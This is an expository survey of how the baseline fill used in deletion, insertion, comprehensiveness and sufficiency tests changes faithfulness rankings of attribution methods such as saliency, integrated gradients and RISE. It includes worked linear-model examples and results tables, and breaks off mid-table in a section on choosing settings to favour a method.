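# Baseline choice in perturbation-based tests of attribution faithfulness

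## How removal-based faithfulness scores work

An attribution method scores each feature of a model's input for its importance to one prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. For an image classifier, the scores form a heatmap over the picture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a typical use. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detected a cow as well as sheep in a photo of several sheep, one of them black. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, which the model may have misclassified because its training data contained few like it.

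Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model used. Human judgement is a poor guide to it, because a heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. A correct heatmap can also disagree with human labels. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct but does badly against a box that a person has drawn around the car.

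Researchers often test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest, running the model again and measuring how far the output falls. But most models cannot take an input with missing values. A network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a number in every position, so in practice researchers replace the removed features with other values, called the baseline. Every score described below depends on the baseline, and changing it can reverse which of two attribution methods looks more faithful.

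### The attribution methods under test

Eight methods come up again and again in this literature:

- Saliency takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel, meaning how much the score would move if the pixel changed very slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.
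- Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how far the score drops.
- RISE runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, with more weight on those that left the score high.
- Grad-CAM combines the feature maps inside a convolutional network into a coarse heatmap, weighting each map by its average gradient.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back from output to input, layer by layer, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score.
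- Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could join the input.

Some attribution methods need a baseline themselves. Integrated gradients starts its path from one, occlusion covers a patch with one, and RISE dims pixels to zero. A method's baseline need not match the baseline of the test that scores it.

### Deletion and insertion

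Let x be the input and f(x) the model's output for the class in question, either as a probability or as the raw score from which the model computes it. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) write the replacement step as a function Π(x, S), which returns x with every feature in the set S put into its baseline state. Let Tᵢ be the set of the i features that the attribution ranks highest, out of d in all.

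The deletion test then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact input and record f(x).
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with the baseline, run the model again and record the output. For images, testers usually replace a batch of pixels at each step to save time.
3. Carry on down the ranking until the whole input is baseline.
4. Plot the recorded outputs against the fraction of features replaced. The deletion score is the area under this curve.

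The output at step i is

f(Π(x, Tᵢ)).

If the attribution has found what the model relies on, the output collapses early and the area is small, so lower is better. Insertion goes the other way. It starts from an input made only of baseline and restores the real features, most important first. The output at step i is

f(Π(x, all features except Tᵢ)),

and the insertion score is the area under that curve. Higher is better.

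When both tests use the same fill, the deletion curve ends at the value where the insertion curve starts, which is the model's output for pure baseline. If the model happens to score a plain grey rectangle highly for the class, that value is high whatever the attribution. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts far from it, at an arbitrary image (all black, in that work).

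Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out an earlier version of the test. Their input changes one region at a time:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ),

where rₖ is the k-th region in the ranking and g is the operation that wipes out its information. The baseline sits inside g. They summarise the curve by the area over it,

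AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ), summed over k = 0, …, L,

and average that over all images. A larger value means a steeper fall, which is better.

This order of removal is called most relevant first, or MoRF. Testers can also remove the least relevant features first (LeRF), and a good attribution then keeps the output high for as long as possible. Some papers use MIF and LIF for the same two orders, with "important" in place of "relevant". If LeRF removal and insertion use the same fill, they produce the same images in reverse order, so the areas under their curves are equal. Testers also remove features in random order as a reference, which any informative attribution ought to beat.

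### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two further scores are common for text. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets in which annotators marked the snippets that support each label. Here the explanation is a selection R, such as the ten words with the highest scores, and there is no curve to trace:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(Π(x, R))

sufficiency = f(x) − f(Π(x, all features outside R)).

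Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the selected features are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features are kept, and it should be small. The baseline affects sufficiency especially strongly, because if the selected features make up a tenth of the input, the baseline fills the other nine-tenths. With text, a tester can also delete words instead of replacing them, but this creates other problems.

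### A deletion curve by hand

Take an image of four patches, each of brightness 1, and a model that computes

f(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄.

An attribution that ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4 has the order right. Replacing the patches with black (brightness 0) in that order lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0. The averages of neighbouring outputs are 0.8, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve is (0.8 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05) × 0.25 = 0.375. The worst possible ranking, 4, 3, 2, 1, gives 0.625.

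If the fill is mid-grey (brightness 0.5) instead of black, the outputs for the correct ranking become 1.0, 0.8, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.5, and the area rises to 0.688. The correct ranking tested with grey therefore gets a worse deletion score than the worst ranking tested with black. Random ordering averages 0.5 with black and 0.75 with grey, so the correct ranking's lead over random ordering halves, from 0.125 to about 0.063.

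The other scores shift too. With patches 1 and 2 as the selection R, the same model and the same correct ranking give:

| Score | Better when | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.625 | 0.813 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A grey fill improves the insertion and sufficiency scores and worsens the deletion and comprehensiveness scores because it changes the image less. The correct ranking scores best under both fills only because all four patches are equally bright.

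### What testers put in the hole

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) finds that existing proposals almost unanimously define a baseline as missingness, an input from which the model can draw no information. The proposals differ on what such an input looks like.

| Baseline | What the region looks like afterwards | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Black, or a dull grey if the pipeline has already subtracted the average colour | A fixed number |
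| Dataset mean | A flat patch in the average colour of all the photos | The dataset |
| The image's own mean | A flat patch in the average colour of this photo | The whole image, including the removed pixels |
| Blur | A soft smear that keeps colours and large shapes but loses edges and texture | The removed pixels and their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Coloured static, with every value in the range equally likely | Chance |
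| Gaussian noise | Coloured static clustered around a central value | Chance |
| Shuffled pixels | Confetti in the photo's own colours | The image's own pixels |
| Patch from another image | A sharp piece of an unrelated scene, usually with a visible seam | Another photo |
| Inpainting | A plausible continuation of the surroundings, such as grass where a dog stood on a lawn | The remaining pixels and a generative model |

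The list is not complete. Picard and colleagues tested eleven fills, two of which scramble the image's frequencies rather than its pixels.

The first row is ambiguous because "zero baseline" can mean black in one paper and grey in another. Standard pipelines for ImageNet, the large photo collection on which many classifiers train, subtract the dataset's mean colour from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation. Replacing pixels with zero before this step makes them black, while doing so afterwards gives them the mean colour, which is a grey.

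Three of the fills also keep some of the information they are meant to remove. Blurring a goldfish leaves an orange blob, and the image's own mean and the shuffled pixels retain some of its colour. Some tests replace the pixel with noise, while others add noise to the pixel, which keeps its original value as part of the result.

### Marginal and conditional fills

Apart from the table's categories, a fill can be marginal or conditional, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. A marginal fill comes from p(removed), the distribution of the removed features on their own, while a conditional fill comes from p(removed | remaining), their distribution given everything still visible. When the fill is random, the tester averages the model's output over several draws. A constant such as black is grouped with the marginal fills because it doesn't depend on the rest of the image.

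Suppose a tester removes "marital status" from a personal record whose remaining columns describe a six-year-old. A marginal draw will often return "married", because many people in the data are married, while a conditional draw will return "single".

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings many attribution methods under one framework, compares several ways to fill in missing features that differ in how far they treat features as independent. After a fixed default, the crudest is to draw from a uniform distribution over possible values. The product of marginals draws each feature separately, so every missing pixel in a photo would come from a different picture. The joint marginal draws all the missing features together from one other example, which for a photo means taking the patch from another image. The conditional distribution is harder to use because it is unknown for photographs,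 but inpainting approximates it with a generative model. Instead of drawing samples, *Explaining by Removing* trains a second model to match the original's predictions when features are missing.

Marginal fills produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as married six-year-olds, and the model's response to these out-of-distribution inputs may be arbitrary. Conditional fills keep the input plausible but can restore the evidence the tester meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first and the tester deletes it, but the inpainting model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow.

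### The fills in the original tests

The choice of replacement value hardly came up at first. Samek and colleagues were extending an earlier test on black-and-white digit images, where each pixel had two possible values and removing a pixel meant flipping it to the other value. The whole family of tests came to be called pixel flipping for this reason. By 2020, when *How Much Can I Trust You?* appeared, a "flip" could mean substituting zero or a random value.

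Pixels in colour photographs have no opposite value to flip to. Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with values drawn uniformly at random. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score, and they did not want to tie the analysis to one specialised way of removing information. This reasoning is attractive, but uniform noise covers only a narrow range of replacements, because 81 randomly drawn pixels practically always look like static rather than a smooth patch of sky or a strip of fur.

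They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness and stopped after 100 blocks, when noise covered 15.7% of the image, so their curves ended far short of a fully replaced image. On 5,040 images from each of three photo collections, layer-wise relevance propagation did better than saliency and deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's operations backwards. On one collection, saliency did worse than random ordering.

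Petsiuk and colleagues, who gave deletion and insertion their present form in 2018, used a different fill for each. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, which is zero in their pseudocode. They argued that blurring a small region does too little, because a good classifier can reconstruct the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse colour that survives the blur. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photo, because they worried that restoring pixels onto a constant canvas could create false evidence. If the first pixels restored happen to form an oval, for example, the classifier may label the image a balloon. Blur leaves no such sharp outlines. They added that a blurred start gave higher scores for all methods, but this is a weaker argument, since raising every score does not necessarily make a test better at telling good attributions from bad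 ones.

RISE, their own method, came first on both tests with these fills. On ResNet50, its deletion score was 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. Its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for occlusion. RISE builds its heatmaps by dimming pixels to zero, so the method and the deletion test used the same fill.

### What the toolkits do by default

Many researchers now run these tests from a software library, and the library's default often determines the baseline. *Quantus* (2022), which introduced an open-source toolkit of the same name for evaluating explanations, gives the pixel replacement strategy as an example of a single setting that influences how methods rank. The toolkit's pixel-flipping test fills with "black" unless the user chooses "white", "mean", "random" or "uniform". Its version of the Samek test also defaults to black, in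 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so the default settings do not reproduce the original 2015 test, which used uniform noise in blocks of 9 by 9.

Other libraries make similar choices. The image masker in attribench and a related fidelity score in pnpxai both fill masked pixels with 0.0 by default. In normalised photos, 0.0 is the average colour, not black. Captum instead has users supply the perturbation for its infidelity measure.

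Quantus's Gaussian noise function adds noise to the existing pixels, with a default standard deviation of 0.01. Normalised ImageNet values range from about −2.1 to 2.6, so the default noise barely changes the features it is supposed to remove.

In *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*, the Quantus library prints a warning that pixel flipping is "likely to be sensitive to the choice of baseline value". The warning includes instructions for turning such messages off. Quantus' *User guidelines* list the perturbation function among the settings that usually change results significantly, and recommend running a random explanation alongside the real ones as a control.

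## Why the baseline decides the winner even in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate its output for any input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Even so, Picard and colleagues showed that the optimal attribution method for the same linear model can change depending on how features are removed. A few lines of algebra are enough to explain why.

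### The best order of removal

Write the model as f(x) = w·x + c, where w holds the weights and c is a constant, and let the tester replace each feature xᵢ with a fixed value bᵢ. The replacement lowers the output by

aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ),

whatever the other features are at that moment. If aᵢ is negative, the output rises.

Now number the features in the order in which the tester removes them. After k removals the output is f(x) − (a₁ + … + aₖ). Adding up the outputs after each of the d removals gives

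deletion score = d·f(x) − [d·a₁ + (d − 1)·a₂ + … + 1·a_d].

The multipliers fall from d to 1 because the first removal affects all d outputs and the last affects only one. The area under the curve differs slightly from this sum, but Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point out in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the difference is the same for every order, so the winner is the same under both measures.

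The term d·f(x) is the same for every ranking, so the ranking with the largest bracketed sum has the lowest score. By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products of two lists is largest when both lists are sorted in the same order. The largest multiplier must therefore be paired with the largest aᵢ, so the best ranking orders features by descending wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Changing the baseline bᵢ changes these values and can therefore change the best ranking.

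Insertion has the same optimum. It starts from f(b), and each restored feature adds its aᵢ:

insertion score = d·f(b) + [the same bracket].

In a linear model, the deletion and insertion scores add up to d·(f(x) + f(b)) for every ranking, so insertion adds no information beyond deletion. Comprehensiveness is the sum of aᵢ over the selected features, and sufficiency is the sum over the rest. For a selection of fixed size, both are best when the selection contains the features with the highest aᵢ.

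Hama and colleagues extend the result to additive functions, which apply a separate curve to each feature and add up the outputs. Here aᵢ is the curve's value at xᵢ minus its value at bᵢ. The result also holds for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability that rises with the sum. Removing the features with the largest aᵢ first gives the lowest sum, and therefore the lowest probability, at every step.

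### A worked example

With w = (2, 1), x = (0.6, 0.9) and c = 0, the intact output is 2.1. There are only two possible rankings. Each score below is the sum of the outputs after the first and second removals, and lower is better.

| What happens to a removed feature | Change in output, feature 1 | Change in output, feature 2 | Score with feature 1 first | Score with feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
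| Becomes 0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Becomes 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Becomes 1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Gains uniform noise between 0 and 1 (average) | +1.0 | +0.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

With a fill of 0, removing feature 1 first leaves outputs of 0.9 and then 0, a faster drop than the 1.2 and 0 from removing feature 2 first. With a fill of 0.5, feature 2 should go first. Feature 1 has twice the weight, but its value of 0.6 is so close to the fill that replacing it lowers the output by only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for feature 2. The winner changes at a fill of 0.3, where both removals lower the output by 0.6.

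With a fill of 1, removing either feature raises the output, because the fill is higher than either feature's value. No ranking can make the output fall, but the one that raises it more slowly still wins the test.

In the previous section's four-patch image, changing the fill multiplied every aᵢ by the same factor, so their order did not change. When the features differ in value as well as in weight, changing the fill can change the order of the aᵢ.

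### Which methods produce which ranking

Most of the methods under test reduce to short formulas in a linear model:

- Saliency returns the weights w. So does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.
- Gradient times input returns wᵢxᵢ.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion return wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where b is the method's own baseline.
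- RISE returns half of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant shared by all features, provided its masks switch each feature on or off independently with equal probability.

Under Picard and colleagues' first proposition, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the lowest possible deletion score with a zero fill, provided that integrated gradients and occlusion also use zero as their baseline. This follows from the derivation because wᵢ(xᵢ − 0) = wᵢxᵢ. Saliency can miss this minimum. If x were (0.3, 0.9), saliency would still rank feature 1 first and score 0.9, while the other four methods would rank feature 2 first and score 0.6.

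In the other proposition, the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature instead of replacing it. The noise averages 0.5, so each removal raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and removing the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest score. Picard and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the best ranking runs from the largest weight to the smallest, and that saliency and SmoothGrad are therefore now optimal. In the example, the smallest-first order scores 6.2 and saliency's order scores 6.7, the worst possible result.

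The error comes from a missing minus sign. The proof for the zero fill omits the minus sign on the removed contributions but sorts the features as if it were there, so it reaches the right answer. The noise proof sorts them the same way, but the plus sign in its sum is correct, so the sorting is wrong.

Part of the proposition still holds, because the two procedures reward different rankings even though saliency does not score best under the noise that Picard and colleagues specify. The best order under the zero fill depends on both w and x, whereas under added noise it depends only on w, because the noise leaves the original value in place and so the change in output does not depend on x.

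Saliency does win if the score ignores the direction of each change. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, used such a score on a neural network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 test cases, they either set features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and recorded the absolute change in the prediction. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion did best with zeros, as did LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit a simple model to the network's outputs on masked inputs. Saliency and SmoothGrad did best with noise. The pattern held for other networks and for a dataset of credit applications. This result depends on taking the absolute value, because Gaussian noise averages zero, so in a linear model the signed changes would cancel out and all rankings would tie.

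The noise proposition also does not cover the noise fills in Picard and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, which *replace* pixels with noise. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with a random value has the same average effect as replacing it with the mean of the noise. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 therefore acts on average like a fill of 0.5, and normal noise centred on zero acts like a zero fill.

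Saliency describes the linear model correctly even though it scores worse than gradient times input under the zero fill. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model exactly when the model is simple enough. For continuous data, saliency meets this criterion because it returns w itself, while gradient times input does not. Gradient times input still scores better on the zero-fill test because the test measures how much the output changes when a feature's value xᵢ is replaced with zero, whereas a weight is the rate at which the output changes with the feature.

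### When the method and the test share a baseline

A method that computes its scores with baseline b returns wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is the same quantity that a test with baseline b measures. In the worked example, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives scores of 1.2 and 0.9, so it ranks feature 1 first. With a baseline of 0.5, it gives 0.2 and 0.4, so it ranks feature 2 first. Each version scores better than the other on the test that uses its own baseline.

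This casts some doubt on RISE's win in the 2018 deletion test, where both RISE and the test used a zero fill. The shared fill can't explain all of RISE's success, though, because RISE also won the insertion test, which used blur.

An attribution method and a deletion test that share a baseline also miss the same pixels. If a pixel already has the baseline's value, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero and the pixel gets no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. A deletion test with a black fill cannot detect this omission, because replacing black with black changes nothing. *Explaining by Removing* gives a similar example with handwritten digits. The gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the gap's pixels are already zero, so methods that remove pixels by setting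 them to zero give the gap no importance.

Experiments on neural networks show the same advantage. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines for integrated gradients on 1,000 photos, and the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them.

*Explaining by Removing* tested the effect in both directions on 100 handwritten digits. It computed one set of Shapley values by filling removed parts of the image with zeros and another by using a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. The deletion score tracked the original model's loss, which rises as predictions get worse, so a higher score meant a better attribution.

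| How the test handles removed pixels | Shapley values with zeros | Shapley values with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Uses a new model trained on incomplete inputs | 0.69 | 3.73 |

In the last row, none of the attribution methods used the new model, but the surrogate version still won easily. *Explaining by Removing* attributes this to both the new model and the surrogate approximating the conditional distribution of the missing pixels. A test that looks impartial can therefore favour a method whose fill differs from its own, as long as both fills are based on the same idea.

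In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much it matters on ResNet50 that the attribution and the test use the same fill. They divided photos into 25 regions and computed Shapley values with four fills: the dataset's mean colour, a patch from a training photo, a colour drawn from the image, and classical inpainting from the surrounding pixels. They then tested all four sets of values with each of the four fills and scored every test in two ways. The values computed with the same fill as the test came first in six of the eight comparisons and lost the other two by only 0.0015 and 0.0007.

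But a mismatch often lowered the score only slightly. One of the two scores was the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. Higher is better, and a random ordering gets zero. When the test used the inpainting program, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched version scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35. PredDiff, which removes one region at a time, scored 0.33 even though its fill matched the test. Averaging over many combinations of regions, as Shapley values do, helped more than matching the test's fill.

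Blücher and colleagues found this reassuring, but the margin did not hold in another of their tests, where a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, filled the gaps. None of the Shapley values in that comparison were computed with the diffusion fill. On most-relevant-first removal, the improvement over random ordering was 0.20 for Shapley values computed with the mean colour, 0.21 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.22 for the best Shapley version. When methods are this close, the choice of fill can determine their ranking.

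### What a linear model cannot show

The four methods that tie under the zero fill do so only because the model is linear. Neural networks often saturate: their output rises quickly as evidence appears and then flattens, so the gradient can be close to zero for a feature the prediction depends on heavily. Suppose feature 1 in the worked example can contribute at most 1 to the output. At x₁ = 0.6 it has reached this limit, so its gradient is zero and gradient times input ranks it last. Setting it to zero still lowers the output more than setting feature 2 to zero, by 1.0 against 0.9. Integrated gradients and occlusion, both with a zero baseline, still rank the features in the best order, but gradient times input does not.

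If a model's response to a feature is curved, replacing the feature with one baseline value can leave the output unchanged, while another value changes it. Han and colleagues show this with sine functions. If the output is sin(πx) and x is 1, replacing x with 0 leaves the output at 0, while replacing it with 0.5 raises the output to 1.

Linear models also have no interactions, so the effect of one feature never depends on another. In an example from Hama and colleagues, restoring feature 1, 2 or 3 alone adds 3, 2 or 1 to the output. If features 1 and 2 overlap, like the two ears of a dog, so that together they add 3.5 instead of 5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, and the ranking is 1, 2, 3. But the best insertion order is 1, 3, 2, because the second ear adds little once the first is visible. Its outputs, summed over the three steps, total 11.5, against 11 for the Shapley ranking.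 For deletion, where a lower total is better, the Shapley ranking is still the best, with 4 against 5 for the order 1, 3, 2. Insertion and deletion no longer have the same optimum, so a method can share the test's baseline and still not come first.

Conditional fills create interactions between features even when the model is linear. If two features always have equal values, removing one changes nothing while the other is visible, because the fill restores the missing value. The output changes only when both are removed, so the fixed aᵢ of the derivation no longer exist.

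A linear model applies the same weights to a half-grey photo as to an ordinary one, but a deep network trained on ordinary photos lacks this consistency and may treat the grey itself as evidence for some class. When a change of baseline reverses the ranking of two methods on a real classifier, the cause may be the arithmetic of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar image, or both.

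## How often rankings of attribution methods reverse in image models

On real image classifiers, changing the baseline can reorder a whole ranking of attribution methods or barely change it, depending on how much the baselines differ and how far apart the methods originally scored. Some of the most striking counts of reversals come from experiments that also changed the patch size or the model, so the baseline does not explain all of the disagreement in them.

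### Changing only the fill

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) reversed a ranking of attribution methods by replacing pixels with blur instead of uniform noise. They ran a deletion test on 1,000 MNIST images, which show white handwritten digits on black, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, as the classifier. The test replaced 28 of each image's 784 pixels at each step, and lower scores are better.

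| Attribution method | Noise fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |

Saliency ranks first with a noise baseline, while relevance propagation moves from last place to first with a blur baseline. The scores are far above 1 because Wickstrøm and colleagues apparently add up the outputs of all 28 steps without dividing by 28.

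Saliency led relevance propagation by 4.96 with noise but trailed it by 3.65 with blur, a reversal too large to be due to the random choice of images. If the outputs are probabilities, as the size of the scores suggests, two methods can differ by at most 28 on any one image. The standard error of their average difference over 1,000 images is then at most 28/√1000, or about 0.9. Both gaps are more than four times this maximum.

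The linear model suggests a possible cause. Basic relevance propagation gives no credit to zero-valued pixels, so it ranks a black background low. Blur leaves most of the background black, so the low ranking does not hurt its score. Noise turns the background into static, which can change the output substantially, and saliency can rank background pixels highly because it depends only on the gradient.

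Picard and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 11 fills and 14,000 heatmaps in all. They repeated this with 9 fills and 6,000 heatmaps on a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches. Within each model, only the fill changed. The deletion rankings varied widely on both models. The insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50, which they put down to the unfamiliar images at the start of the insertion test. The insertion rankings varied more on the transformer, and they suspect this was due to its architecture and the altered images used in its training.

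Ranks do not show how far apart the methods' scores are. Two nearly tied methods can swap places after a very small change, and a chart of ranks makes this look the same as a substantial reversal.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores that can be used to count reversals and measure their size. It tested black, mean-colour and blurred fills on three ImageNet classifiers: the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, with 16- and 32-pixel patches, and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Each transformer had ten entries and ConvNeXt had seven, two of which scored almost identically. Treating those two as one leaves 105 pairs of entries across the three models.

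Switching the fill from black to blur reverses the order of 3 of the 105 method pairs on deletion. The methods in each of these three pairs scored within 0.005 of each other under both fills. On insertion, the same switch reverses 10 pairs, and some of these changes are larger and alter which method ranks first. The table gives insertion scores for the leading methods, where higher is better.

| Model and attribution method | Black | Mean colour | Blur |
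|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TIS | 0.5555 | 0.6000 | 0.6727 |
| ViT-B/32, AHA | 0.5266 | 0.5988 | 0.6985 |
| ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM | 0.5948 | 0.6612 | 0.6242 |
| ConvNeXt, AHA | 0.5684 | 0.6237 | 0.6315 |

TIS removes subsets of a transformer's input patches and measures the effect. AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, is a network they trained to do well on deletion and insertion. They report results with and without extra refinement for each image, and the table shows the refined version. On ViT-B/32, AHA ranks third with a black baseline, behind TIS and one other method, and first with blur. On ConvNeXt, it ranks second with black, fourth with the mean colour and first with blur.

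Nine of the ten insertion reversals involve one of the two AHA entries, so most of the instability comes from a single method. AHA scores individual pixels, whereas TIS and Grad-CAM produce coarser maps. Restoring scattered pixels onto a black canvas creates many sharp edges. Blur softens these edges, which may be why AHA gains so much from it. A similar concern led Petsiuk and colleagues to start their insertion test from a blurred photo.

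### Why the studies disagree about how much moves

Picard and colleagues found deletion less stable than insertion, but Schinagl and colleagues' scores show the opposite. One obvious difference between the studies is the fills they used. Schinagl and colleagues used only smooth fills (black, the mean colour and blur), while Picard and colleagues also used random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies.

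Measurements by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, fit this explanation. They scored 256 ImageNet photos on ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, using three fills. For each attribution method, they correlated the images' scores with one fill against their scores with another, then averaged the correlations over the methods. A correlation of 1 means that both fills rank the images in the same order.

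| Fills compared | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour and blur | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mean colour and noise | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Blur and noise | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The two smooth fills agree well on both tests. Noise agrees less with either, especially on insertion. Part of the difference between the tests may come from where they stop. Gevaert and colleagues replace at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion test, so most of the photo stays visible. If their insertion test also covers only the first 15%, the model's input is mostly fill throughout.

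Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different fills give largely redundant information, and they advise choosing one suitable fill for the dataset instead of running many. Their correlations are not enough to support this advice, because they compare images within one method, and two methods can swap ranks even if each keeps its images in the same order. Suppose that method A scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three images with one fill and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with another, while method B scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with both. Each method's correlation between the two fills is 1, but A scores lower than B with the first fill and higher with the second.

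### Forty ways to run the same test

The most quoted count of reversals comes from Blücher and colleagues' 2024 experiments. They tested 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000 patches per image) and two versions of ResNet50 trained differently. The fills were the same five as in their Shapley value tests, including the two kinds of inpainting.

On 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photos, one study ranked a random ordering and six attribution methods: saliency, integrated gradients, versions of both that average over noisy copies of the image, gradient times input, and relevance propagation. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings with the most relevant features removed first and 23 with the least relevant removed first.

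A count like this treats a swap near the bottom as a new ranking, just like a change of winner. But the winner changed too. Blücher and colleagues give this example with three of the methods, listed from best to worst:

| Removal order | Patch from a training photo | Diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, saliency | Relevance propagation, saliency, integrated gradients |
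| Least relevant first | Relevance propagation, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, saliency |

Changing the fill moved integrated gradients from first place to last in one removal order and from last to first in the other. In some of the 40 set-ups, random ordering beat established attribution methods. These were the set-ups in which the model's output fell fastest when patches were removed at random.

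Blücher and colleagues also measured how much each setting affects the model's output. They removed patches in random order, so that the result did not depend on any attribution method, and recorded the area under the output curve. Varying the fill typically changed this area by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the choice of model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

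The fill has the largest effect on the model's response, but not necessarily on the rankings. Blücher and colleagues scored each ranking by its agreement with the most common ranking and tested how well each setting predicted that agreement.

| Setting | Correlation, most relevant first | Correlation, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Fill | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Model | 0.23 | 0.22 |

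Patch count predicts the rankings as well as the fill does in one removal order and better in the other, even though the comparison favors the fill. Patch counts have a natural order but fills do not, so Blücher and colleagues tried every order of the five fills and kept the highest correlation. The figures of 17 and 23 therefore reflect the whole test procedure, not just the fill, and a similar experiment with one patch count and one model could well give lower numbers.

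Fill and patch size also interact. When the fill was the mean colour, the image's own colours or patches from a training photo, the model's output degraded less with few, large patches. With the two inpainting fills, it degraded less with many small ones, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. Patch size therefore matters about as much as the fill, and a paper that reports only the fill is incomplete. Blücher and colleagues propose a combined score to reduce the disagreement, but the score still varied with the baseline when Picard and colleagues tried other fills.

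### Choosing settings to favour a method

If rankings depend on settings, a researcher can look for settings that make a favourite method win. Wickstrøm and colleagues did this deliberately to see how much it could change the rankings. They used only 18 combinations of settings for each dataset, all common in the literature: three patch sizes, three fills (uniform noise, Gaussian noise and blur), and attributions with or without normalisation, which puts different methods' scores on a common scale.

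One search was for the settings that gave a single method its best score, and another was for the settings that most improved one method relative to its rivals. The second search ran once for each of three methods on four datasets, starting from uniform noise, a medium patch size and no normalisation. The table shows which method ranked first.

| Dataset | At the start | Favouring relevance propagation | Favouring saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
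|---|---|---|---|---|
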